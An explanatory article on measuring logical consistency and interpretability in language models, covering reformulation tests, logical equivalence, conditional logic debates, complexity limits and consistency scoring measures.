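# Logical consistency and interpretability in language models: what they mean, how they are measured, and what they show about reasoning failures

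## What are logical consistency and interpretability, and why pursue them as well as accuracy?

Language models are computer programs that have learned, from large amounts of text, to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT and Claude run on them. The usual measure of how well a model reasons is accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Research on reliable reasoning has two further goals. *Logical consistency* means that a model's answers to related questions can all be true together. *Interpretability* is the effort to understand what a model has learned and how its internal computation produced a particular answer.

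*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests models on groups of related questions. The table below adapts one of these groups and adds the answers of three imagined models.

| Question | Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If it is raining, the ground is wet. It is raining. Is the ground wet? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
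| If the ground is not wet, it is not raining. It is raining. Is the ground wet? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| If it is raining, the ground is wet. It is raining. Is it false that the ground is wet? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second question replaces the opening rule with its *contrapositive*, which swaps the rule's two halves and negates both. The third keeps the rule and reverses what the question asks. Both are *reformulations* of the first question, meaning that the answer to the first logically determines the correct answers to the other two. The three together form a *question family*. The third question uses "Is it false that" because a question built around "not", such as Gu and Chen's "Is the ground not wet?", can make a model more likely to agree with the questioner. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) pairs "Is it true that" with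 "Is it false that" for this reason.

Model A answers the original question correctly and then contradicts itself twice. Model B is consistent, since all three of its answers imply that the ground is dry, but the premises rule out dry ground, so all three are wrong. Suppose that nobody has examined the internals of A or B, but engineers have analyzed Model C and found that it answers Yes whenever the prompt contains "not" or "false", and No otherwise. They can explain everything C does, but it still gets the original question wrong and contradicts itself on the second.

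A model can be correct on a given question, consistent, or explained without being either of the others. Correctness is a property of one answer, consistency is a property of a set of answers, and an explanation is people's understanding of the process that produced them. A model that gets every version of a question right is also consistent across those versions, because true statements cannot contradict each other, but ordinary tests seldom include every version. In Gu and Chen's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of 350 original questions correctly, but it got the original and all four reformulations right only 60.3% of the time.

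Consistency also applies across questions that have different meanings. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, cite the question-answering model Macaw, which answered Yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but No to "Does a magpie have wings?". The first two answers together imply that a magpie has wings, so the third contradicts them.

### The logical vocabulary

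Logicians use a few connectives to combine simple statements, such as P ("it is raining") and Q ("the ground is wet"), into complex ones.

- *Not P* is true exactly when P is false.
- *P and Q* is true when both parts are true.
- *P or Q* is true when at least one part is true, including the case where both are.
- *If P then Q* is false only when P is true and Q is false.

The last definition surprises many people because it makes "if it is raining, the ground is wet" true whenever it is not raining. It also shows why a conditional is equivalent to its contrapositive. "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining" is false only when it is raining and the ground is not wet, which is also the only case where the original statement is false.

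*Validity* is a property of arguments, not of single statements, which are true or false. An argument is valid when no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. "If it is raining, the ground is dry; it is raining; so the ground is dry" is valid, even though its first premise is false. "If it is raining, the ground is wet; the ground is wet; so it is raining" is invalid because a sprinkler could have wet the ground, and it remains invalid even when it is raining. The first question in the table is about what follows from two premises, so its answer is Yes even when it is not raining.

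### What happens inside the model

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the token's *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. If "Yes" has a logit of 2, "No" has a logit of 1 and every other token has a negligible probability, the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are about 73% and 27%. The software then either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. With random drawing, the same prompt can yield "Yes" on one run and "No" on the next.

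Nearly all well-known models compute their logits with a *transformer*, a network that consists of a stack of *layers*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe its working parts in a large survey of the field. At each position in the text the model keeps a running vector (a list of numbers), the *residual stream*. Every layer adds to that vector twice:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

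The first addition comes from the layer's *attention heads*. Each head assigns weights to the positions it can read and brings over a mixture of their contents in proportion to those weights. The second comes from an *MLP layer* (short for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately, transforming what is already there and often supplying stored facts. In the rain question, the model produces its answer at the end of the prompt, many positions after "raining" and "wet", and only attention heads can carry information from those words to the end.

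After the final layer, the model turns the last position's vector into logits. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split it into contributions and estimate how much each component raised the logit for "Yes" relative to "No". They usually set aside a normalisation step that rescales the vector. In *mechanistic interpretability*, the branch of the field most relevant here, researchers also intervene on the model, for example by overwriting an internal value to see whether the answer changes. They often summarise their findings as a *circuit*, a subset of components that they propose carries out the task.

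### Finding errors without an answer key

The main argument for measuring consistency is that a contradiction proves an error even when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the general form of this argument. Suppose that whenever inputs satisfy a relation P, their true answers must satisfy a relation Q. If a model's answers to such inputs violate Q, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, and one can check this before the tournament starts.

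Inconsistent answers also set a minimum on the number of errors, even when the correct answers are unknown. If a model gives conflicting answers to 20 out of 100 pairs of equivalent questions, at least 20 of its 200 answers are wrong.

Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human judge. They generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board cannot affect the outcome, and compared the engine's evaluations before and after these changes. In about 80% of positions, the evaluations differed by no more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). In 0.6%, they differed by more than 0.25. The method is attractive because it doesn't require a grandmaster to judge which evaluation is right.

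A consistency check can show that answers conflict, but not which one is wrong. A single conflict shows that a model is inconsistent, but no finite set of agreeing answers can establish that it is consistent in general. Answers can also agree because they share a mistake. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a type of fact, which was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate. The paper also found that, on facts the model BERT-large got wrong under every phrasing, its answers still matched in 48.1% of pairs of phrasings.

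Agreement of another sort lies behind *self-consistency*, a sampling method whose name invites confusion. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, put one prompt to a model many times, let it write out a *chain of thought* (intermediate reasoning) each time, and kept the commonest final answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

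The sum counts how many of the $m$ sampled answers equal $a$. With 40 samples per question, this method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Cheng and colleagues note that some researchers also use "self-consistency" to mean the absence of contradiction.

Voting over one prompt does not make answers to different prompts agree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a majority vote over independent samples converges on the right answer if more than half the samples are right. It can succeed with only 30% right if the wrong answers are spread across several alternatives, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If a model is right 70% of the time on the original rain question and 30% of the time on the contrapositive version, a vote over 11 samples makes it right about 92% of the time on the first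 and 8% on the second. Voting makes each answer more stable, but the chance that the two conflict rises from 58% to about 86%.

### Anticipating failures that no test contains

Accuracy and consistency can be measured only on the questions someone thought to ask. Interpretability is worth pursuing as well because, as Barez and colleagues stress, two models can behave identically on a test while computing their answers in quite different ways. One model might answer the rain question by applying the stated rule, while another says Yes because rain and wet ground so often occur together in its training text. Both would pass, but if the rule were changed to "If it is raining, the ground is dry" and the models were asked whether the ground is dry, the second would fail. Someone who knew how the second model worked could have written that question before seeing it fail.

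The position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers use evidence from a model's internals to repair known faults, catch bad reasoning behind acceptable answers, and generate test questions aimed at the model's likely weak points. It argues that claims about a model's internals must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive to serve these purposes. It rates four common families of methods against these standards and finds that none currently meets all three.

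There is some evidence that interpretability can help predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks where several different rules all give perfect scores on familiar inputs. They predicted which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar inputs using only its attention patterns on familiar ones. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) presents a method that identifies the causal mechanism behind a model's correct answers, then checks whether that mechanism is still at work on a new kind of input. The method treats the mechanism's absence as a warning that the model may be wrong. Neither result shows that we can forecast the failures of a large commercial model, and *Open Problems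 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists prediction in unseen situations among goals that are still far off.

An account of a model's workings can also be false. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors, and no men who are not doctors. A neuron inside it fires equally for "doctor" and "male", so it is impossible to tell from that data which of the two it represents, and therefore whether the model is biased. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the general difficulty as distinguishing explanations that reflect the computation from narratives that people have imposed on it. An explanation can be wrong even when it is based on successful predictions. Li and colleagues disabled attention patterns that had accurately predicted a model's rule, and found that some of them had been suppressing the rule rather than producing it. Barez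 and colleagues add that even a tested mechanism may be only one of several producing a behaviour, so knowing it does not guarantee control.

### How the two lines of research developed

By 2020 researchers had tested language models on negation and found that they tended to affirm both a fact and its negation. Others were using symmetry and transitivity to train question-answering systems. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues tested consistency across a broad set of facts, using 328 phrasings of 38 kinds of fact. For example, a model had to name the same television network after "Homeland premiered on" as after "Homeland originally aired on". The best model they tried, BERT-large, gave matching answers for 61.1% of pairs. Researchers then turned from paraphrase towards logical relations, and by 2025 there was enough work for Cheng and colleagues to classify it by relation, such as negation, implication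 or transitivity. Gu and Chen's test is part of this later work. Each of its reformulations applies a specific logical operation, so a failure points to the operation behind it. Interpretability research is older, and Barez and colleagues trace it to studies of small neural networks in the 1980s. The search for circuits began with image models around 2020 and spread to language models soon after.

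Funders have adopted parts of both goals. DARPA, the American defence research agency, runs *AI Forge* with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The programme lists interpretability first among its three research areas and calls for causal methods that let operators predict, explain and audit a model's behaviour. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a philanthropic agenda for 2026, includes the questions of which signals best forecast failures and when a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its decision.

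## When do two prompts ask the same logical question?

A consistency test assumes that certain answers have to match. If a tester pairs two questions that are not equivalent, a model can answer both correctly and still be counted as contradicting itself. Logicians have an exact definition of equivalence for formulas and, in many cases, a mechanical way to check it. But prompts are in English, and most of the difficulty comes from translating between English and formulas.

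### Equivalence between formulas

An *assignment* gives each simple statement (P, Q and so on) a truth value. Two formulas are *logically equivalent* when they come out the same under every assignment:

$$\varphi \equiv \psi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad v(\varphi) = v(\psi) \text{ for every assignment } v$$

A reasoning question usually contains several formulas. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents such a question as a set of premises and a query. The correct answer is "true" if the query holds in every situation where all the premises hold, "false" if it fails in every such situation, and "uncertain" otherwise. Replacing a premise with an equivalent one doesn't change which situations satisfy all the premises, so the correct answer stays the same. It also stays the same if only part of a premise is replaced with an equivalent part, by what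 logicians call the *rule of replacement*.

The table below lists the rules that testers use most. The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stand for "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". ∀x means "for every x", and ∃x means "for some x".

| Rule | Formula | English pair |
|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | $P \to Q \equiv \neg Q \to \neg P$ | If it is raining, the ground is wet. / If the ground is not wet, it is not raining. |
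| Double negation | $P \equiv \neg\neg P$ | It is raining. / It is not the case that it is not raining. |
| De Morgan (and) | $\neg(P \land Q) \equiv \neg P \lor \neg Q$ | It is not both cold and wet. / It is not cold, or it is not wet. |
| De Morgan (or) | $\neg(P \lor Q) \equiv \neg P \land \neg Q$ | It is neither cold nor wet. / It is not cold, and it is not wet. |
| Material implication | $P \to Q \equiv \neg P \lor Q$ | If it is raining, the ground is wet. / It is not raining, or the ground is wet. |
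| Quantifier rewriting | $\neg\forall x\, A(x) \equiv \exists x\, \neg A(x)$ | Not everything is green. / Something is not green. |

Rules can combine. One of Liu and colleagues' examples starts from the premise "If Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history, then she contributes to film preservation". Its condition has the form C ∨ A, with no negation for De Morgan's law to work on, so the rewrite has to begin by adding two:

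$$C \lor A \;\equiv\; \neg\neg(C \lor A) \;\equiv\; \neg(\neg C \land \neg A)$$

In English, the condition becomes that Aurora does not both fail to collect videodisks and fail to appreciate film history.

Two prompts can mean the same thing without being logically equivalent. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, explain that a logical inference depends only on logical words such as "not", "or", "if" and "must". "A is to the left of B" and "B is to the right of A" are always true or false together, but only because of what "left" and "right" mean. The paraphrases that Elazar and colleagues tested, such as "premiered on" and "originally aired on", also depend on the meanings of non-logical words. A model might fail on those because it doesn't know a phrase, whereas a failure on a pair from the table suggests a problem with how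 it handles the logic.

### Answers that must differ, or that depend on each other

Consistency also covers questions that are not equivalent. Cheng and colleagues define three such relations.

*Negation consistency* requires a model to give opposite answers to P and ¬P, because exactly one of them is true. Meta's Llama-2 70B violated it by answering "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?".

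*Implication consistency* requires anyone who accepts P and the rule P → Q to accept Q. Given that all iron is metal, a model that labels a sample iron must also label it metal. If it labels the sample as not iron, either answer about metal is consistent, since the sample could be copper.

*Transitivity consistency* means that anyone who accepts P → Q and Q → R must accept P → R. Macaw's answers about the magpie violated this.

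These relations rule out different shares of the possible combinations of answers, so someone who answered every question by tossing a coin would violate some relations more often than others.

| Relation | Conflicting answers | How often a coin-tosser conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (P, and a rewrite of P) | Yes–No, No–Yes | 50% |
| Negation (P, ¬P) | Yes–Yes, No–No | 50% |
| Implication (P, Q, with the rule P → Q given) | Yes–No | 25% |
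| Transitivity (P → Q, Q → R, P → R) | Yes–Yes–No | 12.5% |

A model that violates transitivity 10% of the time is doing little better than chance, but the same rate on equivalent pairs would be a good result.

Negation needs particular care when a question is about what follows from premises. Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, wrote 108 short questions about geometric figures, then negated each one so that its correct answer flipped. One original states that every triangle is green and asks whether it is certain that every green figure is a triangle. The answer is No. Asking instead whether it is certain that *not* every green figure is a triangle would leave the answer at No, because the premise doesn't settle whether green squares exist. Raganato and colleagues asked whether there *can* be a green figure that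 is not a triangle, and the answer to that is Yes. Their pair relies on an equivalence between certainty and possibility:

$$\neg\Box P \equiv \Diamond\neg P$$

Here □ means "it must be that" and ◇ means "it might be that".

### Decision diagrams as a canonical form

A truth table can always show whether two formulas are equivalent, but it doubles in length with each added simple statement. An alternative is to convert both formulas into a *canonical form*, which is identical for equivalent formulas and different for all others. Bryant described such a form, now called the *reduced ordered binary decision diagram*, in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986) and used it to check circuit designs.

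The diagram is a flowchart that tests one variable at a time and ends at 1 (true) or 0 (false). It is *ordered* because every path tests the variables in the same order. It is *reduced* because no test has two branches that lead to the same place, and no two parts are identical.

Take the formula F = (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ x₃, with the variables in numerical order. Setting x₁ to 0 and then to 1 leaves two simpler formulas:

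$$F|_{x_1=0} = x_2 \land x_3, \qquad F|_{x_1=1} = x_3$$

A full decision tree for F has seven tests and eight endpoints. Most of them are redundant. When x₁ is 1, the value of x₂ makes no difference, so that test drops out. When x₁ and x₂ are both 0, the result is 0 whatever x₃ is, so the test of x₃ drops out there. The remaining tests of x₃ are identical and merge into one. Three tests survive:

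| Test | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | test x₂ | test x₃ |
| x₂ | end at 0 | test x₃ |
| x₃ | end at 0 | end at 1 |

We can also use De Morgan's law to write F as ¬(¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂) ∧ x₃. Setting x₁ to 0 still leaves x₂ ∧ x₃, and setting it to 1 still leaves x₃, so the diagram is the same.

Bryant proved that this always happens, by induction on the number of variables that affect the result. If none do, the formula is always true or always false, and the only reduced diagram is a single endpoint. Otherwise, the diagram must begin with the first variable that affects the result. Its two branches lead to formulas that depend on fewer variables, and by the induction hypothesis each of those has exactly one reduced diagram. The construction depends only on the formula's values, not on how it is written, so equivalent formulas have the same reduced diagram.

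The variable order has to stay fixed because changing it can change the diagram. If x₃ comes first, F gets a different diagram, which ends at 0 immediately when x₃ is 0. The order can also greatly affect the diagram's size. Bryant considered formulas that are true when both variables in at least one pair are true. With n pairs, the diagram has 2n + 2 nodes if the order keeps each pair together, but $2^{n+1}$ if all the first members come before all the second members. For 20 pairs, the first order gives 42 nodes and the second gives more than two million.

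Drawing a diagram also requires translating the English into a formula. Liu and colleagues, who give a model such diagrams to help it reason, had Llama-3.1-8B translate their English problems. About 74% of the translations had the right structure, but only 15% matched the reference formulas exactly, mostly because the predicate names differed. If "studies cinema" in one prompt and "is a film student" in another become separate variables, the prompts' diagrams will differ even if the writer meant the same thing by both phrases.

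### What English adds to the formulas

Contraposition is the best-known rule that works for formulas but can fail in English. Someone watching a drizzle might reasonably say "If it's raining, it's not raining hard". The contrapositive is "If it's raining hard, it's not raining", which is absurd.

The formulas are still equivalent, because → stands for the *material conditional*, which is automatically true when its first half (the *antecedent*) is false, so the absurd sentence counts as true in a drizzle. Holliday and colleagues write that philosophers, linguists and logicians almost universally regard the material conditional as a very poor match for the English "if". In one of their arguments, a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads *if* someone flips it, however unlikely the flip. But "flipped → heads" is true whenever nobody flips the coin, so if the chance of a flip is 10%, the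 formula has a 95% chance of being true. The material implication rule has the same problem, because "not P or Q" is another way of writing the material conditional.

This problem does not affect every test that uses these rules. In the rain questions adapted from Gu and Chen, the contrapositive is a premise, and the model has to say whether the ground is wet. "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining" and "It is raining" imply that it is wet, by *modus tollens* (from "if P then Q" and "not Q", infer "not P"). Holliday and colleagues class modus tollens as uncontroversial for simple statements like these. The problem arises when the question is whether one conditional follows from another. Adams's *The Logic of Conditionals* (1965) similarly argues that, under certain restrictions, classical logic is safe except when the conclusion is a conditional whose antecedent, once known, would make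 us withdraw a premise. In the drizzle example, learning that it is raining hard would make the speaker withdraw the original remark.

A conditional can be negated in several ways, so a tester who builds a negation pair from one has to choose a reading. On the material reading, the negation of "if A then C" is "A and not C". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* points out that an atheist can reject "if God exists, all criminals will go to heaven", although on this reading the rejection would imply that God exists. Another proposal is "if A then not C". Egré and Politzer, in *On the negation of indicative conditionals*, reject both as the basic meaning, in favour of the weaker "if A, possibly not C".

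"All A are B" raises the question of *existential import*, that is, whether the sentence implies that there are any As. In the traditional logic that descends from Aristotle, "all A are B" implies "some A are B". Modern logic writes the sentence as

$$\forall x\,(A(x) \to B(x))$$

which is true when there are no As at all. English usage goes both ways. "All trespassers will pay a fine" can be true on land that nobody ever enters, but a childless man who says "All my children are at university" has misled his listener. A model that infers "some" from "all" is therefore wrong by the modern standard and right by the traditional one.

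The choice also affects which rewrites are equivalent. Raganato and colleagues treat "all animals are mortal" and "immortal beings cannot be animals" as equivalent, and in modern logic they are. If each sentence implied that its subject exists, they would not be equivalent, because the first would require animals to exist and the second would require immortal beings to exist. Testers can avoid the problem by stating in the prompt that some As exist, or by telling the model which convention to follow.

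A "yes" to a negative question can also be ambiguous. One speaker may answer "Yes" to "Is the ground not wet?" to mean that it is not wet, and another to mean that it is. A model that answers Yes to both "Is the ground wet?" and "Is the ground not wet?" might therefore not have contradicted itself. The albatross example raises the same doubt, although "true" is somewhat clearer than "yes". Raganato and colleagues' wording is safer because the "not" is part of the description of the figure ("a green figure which is not a triangle"), so a Yes can only mean that such a figure is possible.

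Rewriting by rule can also make a sentence hard to parse. Material implication turns the premise about Aurora into a sentence that opens with "It is not the case that Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history" and continues with a second "or". The formula is ¬(C ∨ A) ∨ F, where F means that she contributes to film preservation. Only a comma shows that the negation stops before F. A reader who misses it will read ¬(C ∨ A ∨ F), which means that she does none of the three. A model that changes its answer here may have misparsed the sentence rather than made a logical error.

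### A standard that logicians dispute

Testers could avoid some of these problems by replacing the material conditional with a better account of "if", but logicians have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes nine prominent logics of conditionals based on possible worlds. Contraposition, transitivity and *strengthening the antecedent* (the step from "if P then Q" to "if P and R then Q") are invalid in all nine. An example from Adams is part of the reason for rejecting transitivity. Suppose that if Brown wins the election, Smith will retire, and that if Smith dies before the election, Brown will win. It does not follow that if Smith dies before the election, he will retire.

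Other theorists defend the classical rules, some by arguing that the apparent counterexamples involve a change of context. On this view, the speaker ignores the possibility of Smith's death when remarking on his retirement, and the later mention of his death introduces that possibility. Silva (2019), in *The Logical Web*, takes a minority position in defending the material conditional itself and calling the revisions of classical logic ad hoc.

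The dispute affects how researchers judge language models. Cheng and colleagues illustrate a strict rule that conditional reasoning should follow with the inference from "the match will light if it is struck" to "the match will light if it is soaked in water and then struck." Holliday and colleagues use the same match as a counterexample to strengthening the antecedent. The 29 models they tested largely rejected this form of inference, as well as contraposition. Those rejections agree with human judgement but would count as errors under the material standard. Holliday and colleagues note that at least one other benchmark treats that standard as correct.

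A model's answers can be shown to contradict each other even when the correct answer is in dispute. Holliday and colleagues gave models the premise "Either Fido is inside or Fido must be in the garden" and asked whether adding a second premise showed that Fido was inside. The second premise was either that it's not the case that Fido must be in the garden ("not must") or that Fido might not be in the garden ("might not"). There is a good case for answering No to both versions, because someone with no idea where the dog is could accept all of these premises. The GPT-4 models in the study answered Yes to the "not must" version and No to the "might not" version, yet they also accepted that "might not" implies "not must". Those three judgements cannot all be correct, whatever the right logic of "must" is. The conflict persisted when the models reasoned step by step. It also often appeared when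 leading models received all three questions in one conversation, at a rate that depended on the order of the questions.

### Why no reasoner can be consistent over every rewrite

Even if everyone agreed on the logic, perfect consistency combined with some degree of correctness would be out of reach. Consistency alone is easy, because a respondent who says Yes to everything never gives equivalent questions different answers. But suppose a reasoner must say whether a formula is true under every assignment, and it gets the simplest version of each formula right and never changes its answer between equivalent versions. It must then be right about every formula, however long and convoluted, because each one is equivalent to some simplest version.

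Nobody knows an efficient way to check whether two propositional formulas are equivalent in every case. The problem is *coNP-complete*. If the formulas are not equivalent, a single assignment of truth values on which they differ proves it, but every known method for finding such an assignment, or ruling one out, takes exponential time in the worst case. With 30 simple statements, a truth table has more than a billion rows. Decision diagrams are often faster, but not always. For circuits that multiply two n-digit binary numbers, Bryant proved that at least one output needs a diagram with $2^{n/8}$ or more nodes, whatever the order of the variables. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so unless someone discovers a fundamentally faster method, it would sometimes need an impractically long chain of thought to check equivalence.

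In *first-order logic*, which adds quantifiers and relations between objects, no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of formulas. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it is valid (true in every situation). A formula is valid exactly when it is equivalent to a trivial truth such as "P or not P", so an algorithm that could always decide equivalence could also always decide validity. This limit applies to language models too, because they are computer programs.

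Both results concern formulas of unlimited size, so they cannot explain why a model would fail on the rain questions, which a four-row truth table settles. But they do mean that "this model is logically consistent" is an incomplete claim without a class of rewrites, defined by the rules allowed, how many times they are applied, the size of the formulas, and the readings of "if" and "all". Liu and colleagues, for example, apply material implication, double negation and De Morgan's laws to the general rules in a problem, but leave its particular facts and query unchanged. A model could answer all of their variants identically and still change its answer under contraposition, or when the negation moves into the question.

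## How is consistency scored, and what can a score hide?

Researchers score consistency in several ways, and the same answers can score high on one measure and low on another. The measures differ mainly in whether they require the correct answers and in how they treat a mistake that the model repeats.

### The main measures

The simplest score is the *flip rate*, the share of items on which the answer changes between a question and its equivalent reformulation. If $a_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$ and $a'_i$ its answer to the reformulation, then over $n$ questions

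$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(a_i \neq a'_i)$$

A tester can compute this without knowing any correct answers. *Joint accuracy* on a pair does require them. It is the share of items on which both answers match the correct ones, $y_i$ and $y'_i$:

$$\text{joint accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(a_i = y_i \text{ and } a'_i = y'_i)$$

*Family consistency* extends joint accuracy to all $k$ versions in a question family:

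$$\text{family consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}(a_{ij} = y_{ij})$$

The product is 1 only when every answer in the family is correct. Family consistency is therefore a strict form of accuracy, despite its name. A model that gives the same wrong answer to five equivalent questions never contradicts itself, but it fails this measure. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, apply the same calculation to paraphrases and call the result "reliable capability".

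So a family can fail without containing a contradiction. In Gu and Chen's test, GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting got 92.9% of the original questions right, and it got every question right in 86.6% of the families. Of all families, 13.4% failed, but only 6.3% had a right answer to the original and a wrong answer to a reformulation. In the other 7.1%, the model got the original wrong, and its answers to the reformulations may have agreed with that wrong answer.

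*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed share of agreements and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share to expect by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Cohen proposed it in 1960 for comparing two observers, and a tester can use it in the same way to compare a model's answers to two versions of each question, with no answer key. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it to find out whether people and image-recognition networks make mistakes on the same pictures. Their version compares whether each answer is right or wrong, so it does need the key. If the two accuracies are $p$ and $q$, chance agreement is

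$$c_{\text{exp}} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

| Measure | Needs correct answers? | The same wrong answer to two equivalent questions counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | No | Consistent |
| Joint accuracy | Yes | Failure |
| Family consistency | Yes | Failure |
| Kappa on answers | No | Agreement |
| Kappa on correctness | Yes | Agreement |

### What the accuracies already determine

Suppose a model answers each of five versions correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. Its family consistency is

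$$0.99^5 \approx 0.951$$

or 95.1%. If all its errors fell in the same families the figure would be 99%, and if no two did it would be 95%. Larger families lower the score further. With 20 versions, independent errors bring it down to 81.8%, so family consistency is not comparable between tests whose families differ in size.

By the same arithmetic, if GPT-5.4-mini had been as accurate on every reformulation as on Gu and Chen's originals, its family consistency would have been at least 94.5%, however its errors were spread. It scored 60.3%, so some reformulations must have been much harder for it than the originals.

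The flip rate depends on accuracy too. Take a yes-or-no test on which a model has 95% accuracy on the originals and 75% on the rewrites. At least 20% of its answers must flip, because that many more are right on the originals. At most 30% can flip, because only 5% of the originals and 25% of the rewrites are wrong, and a flip requires one of the two to be wrong. Independent errors give

$$0.95 \times 0.25 + 0.05 \times 0.75 = 0.275$$

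| | Errors overlap as much as possible | Errors are independent | Errors never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75% | 71.25% | 70% |
| Right, then wrong | 20% | 23.75% | 25% |
| Wrong, then right | 0% | 3.75% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 1.25% | 0% |
| **Flip rate** | **20%** | **27.5%** | **30%** |
| Kappa on correctness | 0.27 | 0 | −0.09 |

Geirhos and colleagues derive the general limits on agreement, which for the flip rate amount to

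$$|p - q| \;\le\; \text{flip rate} \;\le\; 1 - |p + q - 1|$$

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), which compares models with compressed copies of themselves, gives the corresponding limits for joint accuracy. Joint accuracy cannot exceed the lower of the two accuracies or fall below $p + q - 1$, so here it lies between 70% and 75%.

A raw flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracies. For the model above, 20% is the lowest flip rate possible, and the drop in accuracy accounts for every flip. For a model with 90% accuracy on both versions, 20% is the highest possible, and none of the flips show up as a change in accuracy. Someone who looked only at accuracy would miss the second model's problem. Faghih and colleagues found a milder case on school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5's majority answer across several wordings differed from its answer to the original wording on 12.7%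 of problems, but using the majority answer changed its accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

Kappa takes accuracy into account, but its highest possible value is lower when the two accuracies differ. With accuracies of 95% and 75%, it cannot exceed 0.27, even if the model's errors overlap as much as they can. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers have used kappa even where the accuracies were far apart. Cohen recommended dividing kappa by its highest possible value, but *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) describes this advice as largely forgotten.

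Kappa also becomes unstable when accuracy is very high. Suppose a model makes one error on 100 original items and one on their rewrites. Kappa is 1 if both errors are on the same item, but about −0.01 if they are on different items. With no errors, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

### Separating contradictions from noise and difficulty

A tester who has the accuracies still doesn't know why the answers flipped. The model may have chosen its tokens partly at random, it may react to any change of wording, or the rewritten sentences may be harder to read.

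The *run-to-run baseline* measures randomness by recording how often the answer changes when the tester repeats an identical prompt. Many researchers try to avoid this randomness by setting the *temperature* to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens, and at zero it always takes the most likely one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested this with two OpenAI models that judged other models' answers. At temperature zero, the flip rate on identical prompts was still 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The likely cause is that the provider's computers process requests in batches and round numbers slightly differently from one batch to the next, which can decide a near tie between two tokens. Some reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, don't let users set the temperature.

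A baseline is useful only if it counts the same thing as the flip rate. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with identical prompts and 57% with altered ones. Those figures count differences in the text, but differently worded replies can give the same answer. Liu and colleagues compared answers instead, and found that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B changed its answer on 2.6% of repeated questions, while the flip rates of the three models they tested ranged from 21.1% to 37.5%. Randomness of that size can't explain the flips, but they measured it only on the original questions. If a rewrite leaves the model less certain, its answers to the rewrite will also vary more from run to run. Running both versions twice would show whether this happens.

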